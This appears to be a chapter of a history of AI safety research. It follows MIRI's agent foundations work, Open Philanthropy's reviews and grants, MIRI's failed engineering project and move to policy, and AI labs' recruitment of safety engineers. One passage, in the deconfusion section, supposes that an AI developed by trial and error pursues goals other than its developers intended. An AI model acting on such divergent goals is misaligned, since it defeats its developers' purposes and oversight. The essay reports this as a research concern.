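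The advisers mostly did not accept MIRI's reasons for the work. The two who reviewed the proof-checking paper doubted that advanced AI would run into the same obstacles as a machine that proves theorems. One expected it to reason mainly by rules of thumb. The other thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were. The adviser's published review of the paper on inductive coherence gave an example of research that seemed more promising. Q-learning, a popular method of reinforcement learning, systematically overestimates how good its situation is, and double Q-learning corrects the error. This was a known fault in a working system, and researchers had shown that fixing it improved results.

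An adviser who read the delays paper was more sympathetic, and thought that systems people understand better are probably safer, which was already a fairly good reason for the work. But none of the four advisers whose reviews the funder published rated the paper they reviewed as more promising than typical safety research.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other work it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced world-transforming AI within twenty years. The funder compared everything it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

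This comparison covers a particular selection of work, much of it by newer staff. Soares had also listed a game theory paper that he thought was more likely to impress reviewers, but the funder did not send it to them. The verdict is therefore better evidence of what another recruit would have added than of the best work MIRI's theorists could do.

### MIRI's answer

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed that neither the paper on delays nor the paper on inductive coherence was compelling on its own. MIRI valued them because logical induction had since combined their two lines of work.

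Soares argued that some criticisms came from reading the papers with a different purpose in mind. A computer scientist who sees a doubly exponential running time thinks the algorithm is useless. Soares was comparing it with older ideals of inductive reasoning that no computer can run, so to him "doubly exponential" mostly meant "computable".

A reviewer of the delays paper asked why it left out the simplest method, which averages several forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to those with good records. Soares replied that the paper contained a case designed to defeat that method. Suppose one flip of a fair coin decides every outcome in a run of predictions, each run is longer than the last, and nobody sees the results until the run ends. After a run of heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has an excellent record, so the method gives that forecaster more weight even though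 the next flip is still uncertain. MIRI cared about such cases because it wanted to predict the results of long computations, which also arrive late and in no convenient order.

Soares conceded two points about the research's relevance. He did not think advanced AI would be built on logic, and he agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make those systems safe without that understanding. He was also more hopeful than his critics that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Academic reviewers could not settle either question by checking the papers' proofs.

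Soares sent the funder his predictions before the reviews, so if MIRI answered a bad review by saying that the reviewers did not share its purpose, it would not be relying only on hindsight. He gave a 60% chance that outsiders would find the coherence paper "meh" and only an 8% chance that they would find the delays paper good. He also foresaw the complaint about ignoring standard methods. He did less well on the proof-checking paper, which he gave a 10% chance of a good review, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delays result incorrect. One reviewer found gaps in that result's proof but thought they could be repaired, and MIRI published clarifications. The predictions show that MIRI knew how its work looked to computer scientists, but not that the work was better than it looked.

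Yudkowsky's comments before the review made it even harder for an unfavourable verdict to count against MIRI. He said that an impressive, difficult proof was a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around", and that techniques useful for safe AI would probably have very simple cores. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would then think, "Oh I could have thought of that." On this view, a verdict of "a day or two" is no insult, but a trivial result would get the same verdict. The view is also hard to reconcile with the institute's search for olympiad medallists, unless finding a simple idea takes more talent than proving a difficult theorem, which is possible but is not something an olympiad tests.

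### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. Because of the review, it recommended $500,000 for one year instead. It thought one could argue for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

This grant is better evidence of esteem than most, because the funder explained what it meant the sum to express. It saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing it fully, and expected to give similar amounts to good academic researchers, though not to the very best. It said MIRI's research alone was not worth that much. Its other reasons included the time MIRI had spent on the review, the technical people MIRI might attract to the field, and the chance that the funder had misjudged the theory. Despite their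 low opinion of most of its mathematics, the advisers and decision-makers also respected MIRI as a pioneer and generally agreed that it deserved some support for its early and detailed description of the problem of giving AI the right values.

The funder had reservations about MIRI's people too. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on safety, for fear of being associated with MIRI. It was also concerned that only one recently hired employee had much hands-on experience of machine learning, because it expected safety research to go best alongside the most advanced work in that field. By 2016, then, an important funder already counted a lack of practical experience against theorists. Karnofsky had never admired theory without experiments, so theorists had not lost standing with him.

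In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. In October 2017, before the two years were up, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called this by far the largest contribution the institute had received. The yearly amount was two and a half times the first grant, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries for research engineers as well as researchers.

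Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher. The funder would not usually have made such a grant on the basis of one review, and it was still sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now had a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

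Letting one enthusiast outweigh a dozen lukewarm readers makes sense for a funder that is willing to see most of its grants fail. An idea that one excellent judge thinks is brilliant and most experts think is worthless is more likely to be a great success than one that everybody considers fair. The review was also evidence about new work, since no outsider had assessed logical induction in 2016.

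The funder described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and considered outstanding by at least one close adviser and by the machine-learning community generally. The theory gained support partly because someone with high standing in machine learning admired it. The theorists did not have enough prestige for their own admiration to secure that support.

Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it had now made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement. It later added $2.65 million over two years, although it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before.

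### The comparison with OpenAI

In March 2017, seven months before MIRI's renewal, the same funder recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI. This was eight times as much per year as MIRI would get, which does not necessarily mean that the funder thought eight times as highly of people who build AI as of people who theorise about it.

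But the money paid for influence over OpenAI, which MIRI could not offer. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It wanted influence because it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within twenty years. Someone who considered agent foundations the best work in the field could have made the same grant for the same reason.

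The organisations' budgets mattered too, because the funder did not like to provide too much of any organisation's income. MIRI had been spending only about $2 million a year, whereas OpenAI had other large sources of money. Personal ties are another reason not to treat the OpenAI grant as the field's judgement of engineers. Amodei and Christiano, who had helped assess MIRI's papers, worked at OpenAI by then and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The funder disclosed all this.

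A closer comparison is Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant of $5.5 million to launch a safety research centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, reported in Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The grant was eleven times the size of MIRI's that year. But Russell was an eminent AI professor, so the difference may reflect academic standing more than any preference for engineering.

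In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI was diverting attention and money from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on making superintelligence safe. He suspected that these groups would eventually find it harder to raise funds. The funder renewed MIRI's grant that October, so it, at least, had not yet begun to choose between MIRI and OpenAI.

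## MIRI's recruitment of engineers and its retreat from research, 2017 to 2024

Two months after Open Philanthropy's larger grant, MIRI announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff within two years, "mostly software engineers". MIRI (2017) explained that it had experiments to run and needed people who could build them. It expected such people to be easier to find than pure researchers who could work largely on their own.

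MIRI wanted these engineers for a set of projects it had started in 2017, not for its machine-learning agenda of 2016. It had scaled back that agenda after a year, when two of its researchers left and a third took leave.

The first two engineers had also done research, so hiring them was not a sharp break with MIRI's past. Jesse Liptrap had spent four years at Google and had a doctorate in mathematics, on the category theory behind a kind of quantum computing. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at a search start-up and had worked on the consequences of proposed AI goal systems at MIRI's first summer fellows programme.

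In November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the change in *2018 Update*. Previously, he said, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". In 2012 the institute had asked for people who could probably win an olympiad medal. Now, Soares said, it could also use excellent engineers from many backgrounds. He wanted "high-end Google programmer levels of capability", but told readers they didn't need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny", a PhD, machine learning experience or any previous research.

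High-end Google programmers are still rare, and the lower bar applied only to the new engineering jobs, not to the mathematics expected of theorists. MIRI (2018) was still hiring for agent foundations, but "at a much slower pace", and it mostly hired people its staff already knew from online forums, visits and summer programmes.

Soares wanted engineers for practical reasons. MIRI had more money than before, and the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. The new work also seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so recruits no longer had to share the leaders' research taste as closely. These are good reasons to hire engineers, but accepting them doesn't require respecting engineers any more than before.

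### Deconfusion

The new projects, like agent foundations, were meant to achieve deconfusion. Soares illustrated the idea with infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 = 0. The mistake is to suppose that one can subtract infinity in the way one subtracts 8. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused as he had been. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out after 1700. He did not have to be as good a mathematician as Cantor to learn them. Once somebody has removed a confusion, other people can learn to think clearly without repeating the work.

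Soares believed that everyone, including himself, was confused about AI in a similar way. A chess computer seems unlikely to take over the world however fast it runs, because it reasons about a board and not the world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the world involves. It can't require correct physics, because hunter-gatherers who thought the forest was full of spirits still reasoned about the world well. Soares said that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he suspected that even his questions about such reasoning were confused.

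He thought the confusion was dangerous because people might build a powerful machine without clearing it up. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and humans ended up pursuing goals that used to coincide with spreading their genes but no longer always do, which is why they use contraception. A powerful AI developed by trial and error may likewise pursue something other than what its developers trained it for.

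Deconfusion is hard for outsiders to respect because it leaves so little to show. Soares said logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give mathematical claims sensible probabilities, not because of any particular theorem. He admitted that abstract arguments were still the main evidence of progress, with only weak support from demonstrations. Anna Salamon, by then a member of MIRI's board, admired the work but said that without the concept of deconfusion she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

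### What the engineers were to build

Most of today's AI systems learn by gradient descent. A program measures how wrong a neural network's answers are, slightly adjusts each of the network's numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and it is very hard to work out from the numbers. Soares thought an advanced system built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even if researchers greatly improved its robustness.

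MIRI was therefore looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". It wanted a method of finding good solutions that was as widely applicable as gradient descent, but whose workings people could understand from the start. Soares did not expect this method to be faster or more convenient than machine learning, or to be able to sort pictures of cats anytime soon. MIRI also wanted to find transparent versions of parts of thinking, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment.

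The engineers would write software that researchers could use to test their intuitions, and infrastructure to make the tests fast. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language whose programs are made of functions much like those in mathematics. Before a Haskell program runs, the computer checks that every piece has the right type, which catches mistakes such as adding a number to a list of names. In some stricter languages, types can express stronger claims, such as that a list is in order, and a program that passes the check amounts to a proof of the claim. Soares promised engineers that they could tell whether their work had succeeded, because the code would either pass its type check or fail it, and a proof would either exist or not. Engineers at OpenAI would more often have had to work out why a system, such as a simulated robot, had failed at its task.

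The new research was much closer to the safety from the ground up that Yudkowsky had defended to Amodei and Steinhardt in 2013, and did not mean that MIRI had converted to deep learning. The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, and Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't like the new work either. The aims were still theoretical, and the engineers were there to help MIRI pursue them faster. Soares said MIRI could have their work "efficiently converted into research progress".

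### Workshops and hires

MIRI found most of its engineers through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality. The workshops were free, lasted four and a half days, and combined discussion of AI risk with rationality training. Buck Shlegeris, a former PayPal software engineer who had joined MIRI's research staff, invited people he thought were "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". MIRI held eight workshops in 2018. One participant joined the staff, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

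Shlegeris also chose candidates for a retraining programme, for which Open Philanthropy provided $150,000. The programme paid technically skilled people to spend three to six months learning what they needed for alignment work. Two people received grants in 2018, and one became a research scientist at another organisation. MIRI also raised intern pay, particularly to attract engineers who had other offers.

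Mathematicians had a separate route, a summer fellows programme aimed at agent foundations. MIRI received more than 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, compared with 50 for 20 places in 2017. The programme had also become more mathematical. Theory was therefore attracting more newcomers while MIRI was trying hardest to recruit engineers. Better publicity may explain some of the increase, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that theory was already out of fashion by 2018.

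By the end of 2018 MIRI had gained three research staff since setting its target of ten, and it expected that gain to reach six to eight by the end of 2019. MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight, one of them on a six-month trial, and that a ninth would arrive in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20. Some of the recruits were the engineers it had advertised for, such as Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Others were not, including Evan Hubinger, who planned to work on making one of Christiano's proposals for prosaic alignment safe, and the ninth recruit, who was about to graduate in mathematics.

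The best evidence that MIRI admired some engineers is its hiring of Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, in 2018. It hired him to pursue his own goal of making programming languages both extremely reliable and efficient. He also advised on the engineering projects and recruited people he knew. Kmett was an exception, since very few engineers get to choose their own research. But Shlegeris had real influence as well, because he decided which other engineers MIRI would consider.

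### Research kept private by default

Soares also announced in the update that most of MIRI's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would share them outside the institute only after an explicit decision to do so.

One reason was the fear of helping people build dangerous AI. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory, and that nobody could tell which in advance. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the rounding error might be. It makes calculations safer but doesn't help anyone speed them up. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily.

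This worry was already affecting the research. Soares reported that he and his colleagues shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and that they thought more freely in private. He also thought that early results were too muddled to be much use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research.

He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less criticism from outside, and would give donors less evidence that its work was worth supporting. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but expected MIRI to suffer most of the other effects in full.

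Anyone could read the logical induction paper and look for mistakes in it, but an engineer considering MIRI in 2019 could not inspect the project they would be joining and had to judge it by the people they met at a workshop. A programmer who was not invited could not practise on the problems at home and send in the results, as Rahtz had been able to do with OpenAI's work. The policy therefore gave MIRI's opinion of a person more weight relative to their published work, even though MIRI had lowered its advertised requirements.

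It also ended a useful check on the theorists. Garrabrant, who led agent foundations, had predicted MIRI's progress in 2018 under five headings. He later judged that the published results fell short of his predictions under three headings and matched them under two. More of the work had stayed private than he expected, so the scores may understate what his team achieved. MIRI then stopped publishing such predictions because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose.

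### The failure of the new projects

In December 2019 Soares said progress had been slower than he expected. He felt less confused each week, which is some evidence of progress, though not evidence that others can examine. He was disappointed to have spent so long on his own confusion and to have so few exciting results.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly for the time left before powerful AI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to different experiments.

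Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. These explanations have quite different implications for the standing of theorists and engineers, but outsiders could not tell which was right because they had not seen the work. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most other people's proposals, so the failure did not win them over to deep learning.

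Agent foundations research had continued throughout. MIRI's two favourites among its public results in 2020 were theoretical. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. During the years when MIRI put most of its effort into engineering, newcomers could read the work of its theorists but not of its engineers, so the engineers had little chance of earning respect outside the institute.

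### The move to policy and communication

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. During that time, it often suggested that researchers and engineers who did not fit its unusual projects apply to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), who had become chief executive the year before, announced a new plan in which policy and communication would probably come before research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

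Bourgon thought that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public had been more willing to discuss extinction than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but that it had a better chance than anything else. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should employ more people to do experiments.

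One reader praised "one of the original and most prestigious alignment research orgs" for its humility in putting research second. MIRI evidently still had prestige as a research organisation three years after its largest project failed. Another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its theorists, Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team, would leave at the end of the month to become independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its work to produce important results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. It praised the team's "stellar work" and called that work a true attempt at one of humanity's most important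 challenges.

That praise may be partly politeness, but MIRI's leaders gave time as their reason, and they could admire a theory while believing it would be finished too late. Engineers had not displaced the theorists either, since MIRI had given up the engineering project first. Under the announcement, one reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI would stop supporting the kind of research a pause would allow time for. A commenter from MIRI's side replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, though the commenter was glad the research existed.

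Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to, asking readers to support him with monthly donations. He was also tired of secrecy. He thought that the lack of feedback slowed secret research down, contrary to some views at MIRI, and that no one had ever made clear to him what would happen if it succeeded. Other organisations for theoretical work have appeared since.

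People still disagree about the old programmes. In the discussion of a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), an employee called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates only loosely match the engineering project's, so the employee may have meant a different effort. A prospective donor had asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and at what cost, but did not get one.

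By then MIRI had about seven people working on communication, including Soares and Yudkowsky, who had just published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It still supported a little alignment research. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement to limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for news and analysis, and reported that the governance team had six papers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In its plans for 2026, MIRI sought people with policy experience, writers who could make dense technical ideas engaging, and researchers who needed little supervision.

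## AI laboratories recruit engineers for safety work, from 2018

In November 2018, Soares told programmers that they did not need a halo of destiny to work at MIRI. That month, 80,000 Hours published a guide for the same audience. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism that advises people on doing good through their careers. Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, wrote the guide. She listed MIRI as an employer, but most of the other employers on her list wanted people to work on machine learning.

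Olsson wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) to accompany a long podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018). In the interview, she and Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer at OpenAI, explained how they got their jobs and what their work involved day to day.

### The guide of 2018

Olsson described two kinds of vacancy. Some safety teams wanted software engineers, with no machine-learning experience required, for tasks such as building a website to collect people's judgements or making experiments run faster. People could apply for these jobs at once if they had a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety, enough skill to pass a software engineering interview at Google, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Other vacancies also required the ability to write and debug machine-learning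 algorithms, which Olsson thought the same applicants might learn in a few months.

Olsson advised beginners to take an online course or persuade their employer to let them spend a fifth of their time on machine learning. After that, she said, they needed at least 200 hours of concentrated practice. They should choose a subfield that mattered to a particular laboratory, read a few dozen of its main papers, and rebuild a few of the algorithms those papers relied on. They didn't have to master a long reading list, invent anything or even work on safety. She urged them to email their plan to the team they hoped to join, because its manager could tell them which parts the job did not require. She also recommended Rahtz's account of reproducing OpenAI's paper on human preferences as an example of the work.

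Olsson's standard, the ability to pass a Google interview, is close to Soares's "high-end Google programmer" but less demanding. When Wiblin asked what fraction of software developers could make the move, she guessed that most could, though many lacked the time to retrain. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless most developers could pass Google's interview.

80,000 Hours also warned readers that research engineering jobs outside safety were likely to be more competitive than those on safety teams. Joining a safety team may therefore have been one of the easier ways into an AI laboratory in 2018, which suggests that engineers did not yet regard safety as the most prestigious work they could do.

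### Six weeks or six years

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford then admitted him to a doctorate in machine learning, although he had almost no experience in the subject. He went on leave after two weeks because he had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea of his own that he thought would make a big difference. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, gave him another reason to stop and think.

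Ziegler decided to apply to MIRI and OpenAI. Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, sent him a colleague's list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning and told him to read them and implement some. Ziegler spent about six weeks on this with a housemate. They got through 20 to 30 papers, reading each for about an hour and a half and discussing it for half an hour. They also implemented a handful of the main algorithms, spending two to ten days on each, and tried them on tasks such as the Atari game Breakout.

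Much of what they learned was how to find out why a program wasn't working. One of the algorithms includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which is supposed to stop the program settling on a habit too early, but theirs settled anyway. When turning the bonus up to its maximum changed nothing, they realised that it could not be affecting the learning. It took them a week to trace the fault to TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, which was silently failing to pass the correction signal through one step of the calculation. They also found that their scores were lower than those of OpenAI's published code mainly because that code prepared the game's images differently, and less because of their bugs.

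MIRI and OpenAI both offered Ziegler a job, so the theorists' institute and the laboratory were competing for the same engineer. He chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team had the most promising approach. (Some good software engineers went the other way. Ziegler recalled a few who tried out for the OpenAI team and found machine learning too painful, one of whom then joined MIRI.)

Wiblin and Harris contrasted the six weeks with a doctorate that might have taken six years. Ziegler thought he had chosen the better path, but his own account weakens the contrast. He had years of programming experience, a housemate who sometimes worked twelve-hour days alongside him, and enough money to spend a few months trying. He admitted his knowledge was "pretty shaky" at the end, and that he had got past some basic interview questions without understanding them well. He doubted many others had attempted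 anything similar, and expected most would need longer.

Ziegler and Olsson also needed personal contacts, though neither needed a doctorate. Ziegler could ask the head of the team what to study. Olsson had left a doctorate in neuroscience in 2016 and written to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly, when OpenAI was hiring quickly. She told Wiblin and Harris that luck had played a huge part, and that people who struggled should not assume they lacked the ability.

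The two routes also prepare people for different jobs. Ziegler had practised turning the mathematics in a paper into a running program, whereas a doctorate is supposed to teach people to find questions worth answering. Olsson still recommended a doctorate to people who needed to work for years under an adviser with very good research intuition. Ziegler's shortcut was possible partly because somebody else had already decided what was worth building. He said that a research engineer could "off-load" some opinions about safety onto other people by choosing a team with a good plan and helping to carry it out.

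By 2019 his method was standard advice. Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who sometimes coached would-be safety researchers for 80,000 Hours, described the bar for safety engineers as "high, but not insanely so" in Bye's *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*. He thought someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance at a top industrial laboratory, and someone from a less prestigious company a fair chance at a top academic one. He advised them to begin by spending a month trying to replicate a paper. If they needed longer to prepare, he thought six months of replications was "much more often the right answer" than six months of mathematics.

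Seven years earlier, Muehlhauser had put mathematical ability first. But Carey was talking to software engineers who wanted engineering jobs. He still mentioned a riskier path for someone "super bright and math-y", with private study leading to a place like MIRI.

### Who chose the questions

Olsson thought job titles were a poor guide and preferred to distinguish four kinds of skill. Ordinary software engineering might mean building a page where researchers can watch their experiments. Implementation means making an algorithm work in code. Research direction means picking problems and approaches that are likely to be productive. Theory means proving things, such as a limit on how well a system can learn from certain data. In her scheme, an engineer mostly does implementation, with some ordinary software engineering and a little research direction, while a scientist is more likely to be good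 at direction and theory.

Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's, but scientists also had to keep up with the literature and come up with new directions. He usually chose his next experiment himself, but the larger ideas he was testing came from the team's scientists. He was the team's first research engineer, and thought he had been useful partly because he took work away from Christiano and their colleague Geoffrey Irving, giving them more time to think about concepts.

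Wiblin asked whether scientists had more influence than engineers over how seriously an organisation took safety. Ziegler mostly thought not, because his colleagues listened to him and he didn't expect that to change much if he became a scientist. Olsson thought that influence in either job depended on having a plan and the skill to carry it out, and that "simply standing nearby and caring" would achieve nothing. She thought an ordinary software engineer at Google could affect what the company released to the public.

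Still, both hoped to do more than implement other people's ideas. Ziegler wanted to develop his own research agenda. He expected OpenAI to keep needing people with their own agendas for a long time, whereas engineers might become easier to replace as the team grew. Olsson said that she could not yet choose a research direction and lead it unaided but was working on it, though she also wanted to become a manager. The roles were fluid in that an engineer could move towards choosing the questions, but neither guest mentioned a scientist who hoped to move towards engineering.

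Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that other people at OpenAI thought highly of the safety team, and that it "probably helps that we're doing legitimate-seeming ML research". Safety researchers inside a laboratory needed the respect of the people who built AI, and were unlikely to earn it with a theorem about ideal agents. Olsson nonetheless thought MIRI's theory was fixing real faults in how people understand intelligence. Ziegler also found the theory appealing but, in line with Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment, preferred work that he could test on techniques people were likely to use.

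### Rank at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain

DeepMind distinguished more sharply between scientists and engineers. In an earlier 80,000 Hours episode, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike explained how to join him there as a research scientist. He advised people to take hard courses in computer science and mathematics, publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, find a supervisor with plenty of time, and meet future colleagues at the main conferences. He said that DeepMind's safety team most lacked people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience.

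Richard Ngo was a research engineer at DeepMind until about 2020. He said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast that many of his DeepMind colleagues would otherwise have been professors, and that DeepMind cared more about academic credentials than OpenAI did and wanted people to have PhDs. He remembered OpenAI as faster, stranger and hostile to bureaucracy. He had great intellectual freedom at OpenAI, but his job was to think about the future of AI, so his experience does not show how OpenAI treated its engineers.

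In a later online discussion, people who had worked at the laboratories disagreed about how much the titles mattered. They said that DeepMind had separate career ladders for scientists and engineers, with different expectations, while OpenAI made no official distinction. One participant knew of engineers at DeepMind who had found it difficult to lead projects. The same person knew someone without a doctorate who had left Google Brain partly because it was restrictive and gone on to lead a team at OpenAI or Anthropic.

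A safety researcher at DeepMind answered that two research engineers in safety were leading projects there at the time. He agreed that most leaders had doctorates, but thought this was because people with doctorates were usually better at leading research. He said he would expect the same pattern if he assigned the roles purely on ability. This pattern doesn't show whether he was right, because an organisation that discourages engineers from leading also keeps them from getting good at it.

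Olsson was happier at Google Brain than the person who left. She said that nobody restricted what she could work on, and that she had spent part of the year on a project she had thought of herself. An engineer's freedom probably depended a good deal on the team and the manager.

In *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah and Irving (2022) described the boundary between research scientists and engineers as blurry. They said that capable engineers could lead projects, and mentioned a recent paper whose last author, often the senior person, was an engineer. Engineers did not need a doctorate, and they said that anyone who shared the team's interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours would probably be worth interviewing. Someone without a doctorate but with comparable research skill could in theory be a research scientist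 too, though they did not expect to see such a candidate.

DeepMind's job advertisements keep more of the older ranking of scientists above engineers. In an advertisement for alignment research scientists, Google DeepMind says that they "lead our efforts" and expects them to come from doctorates, postdoctoral posts or professorships. In DeepMind's *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, the engineer's job is to design algorithms, implement them and check that they work. Designing algorithms takes plenty of judgement, so the engineer does more than follow instructions, but the word "lead" appears only in the description of the scientists.

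### Andy Jones's argument from GPT-3

The best-known appeal for engineers came from Anthropic, the laboratory Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI. In November 2021 Andy Jones, who worked there, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that Anthropic's safety work was short of engineers above all, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same about their own work.

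Jones attributed the shortage to GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) that OpenAI had released in May 2020. It did surprisingly well at a surprisingly wide range of tasks. It might not be dangerous itself, but Jones thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the faults of future, dangerous systems, and that fixing them now would help people fix them later. Researchers who had only been able to predict what might go wrong could therefore run experiments. These required hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage software that large.

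Each step is reasonable, though Jones offered two of them only as plausible, and the conclusion is less convincing if future systems fail in ways that weak ones cannot. Christiano had made a similar case for studying existing techniques in 2016, when researchers still lacked the ideas to know which experiments to run. By the time Jones wrote, they had experiments in mind but could not build them fast enough. Jones explained why this kind of research needs engineers, but not how much of the field should be doing it, though he wrote that experiments should never be the whole of AI safety. Critics have since objected that much of this engineering mainly made AI more capable.

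Anthropic had also created part of its shortage of engineers by choosing to study large models. An institute of logicians could have agreed with the whole post without needing to hire engineers.

### The pull-request test

Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. A library is code that other programmers build on, and PyTorch, which many researchers use to train neural networks, is one of the largest. Programmers propose changes to it through pull requests, which its maintainers can accept or reject. Jones liked the test because he and his colleagues did very similar work all day, so someone who could get a change into PyTorch could probably get one into Anthropic's private code.

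Unlike an olympiad medal, this standard was open to people of any age, who could practise for it on public code and learn from the maintainers whether they had met it. It also tested them on the work itself, rather than on a talent that may be useful for the work. However, Jones listed two firm requirements for engineers at Anthropic, that they be "great" and easy to get on with, and readers soon asked what "great" meant.

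One reader thought the word too vague and pointed out that engineers can be great in ways unrelated to machine-learning libraries. Jones replied that he had deliberately left it broad. He and several other engineers in AI safety had made serious attempts to define great software engineering, but had kept focusing on details and missing the whole. They were looking for skill that is hard to put into words, and the pull request was the best description of it they had. Muehlhauser had defended the olympiad similarly in 2012.

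A reader also objected that the test partly measures familiarity, since a person must know a library well to see what it lacks. The reader suggested that safety engineers publish one or two hard practice problems so that people could quickly test their own skill. This seems a clear improvement for outsiders, because a good engineer who has never used PyTorch can't easily judge what they could contribute to it and may underestimate themselves.

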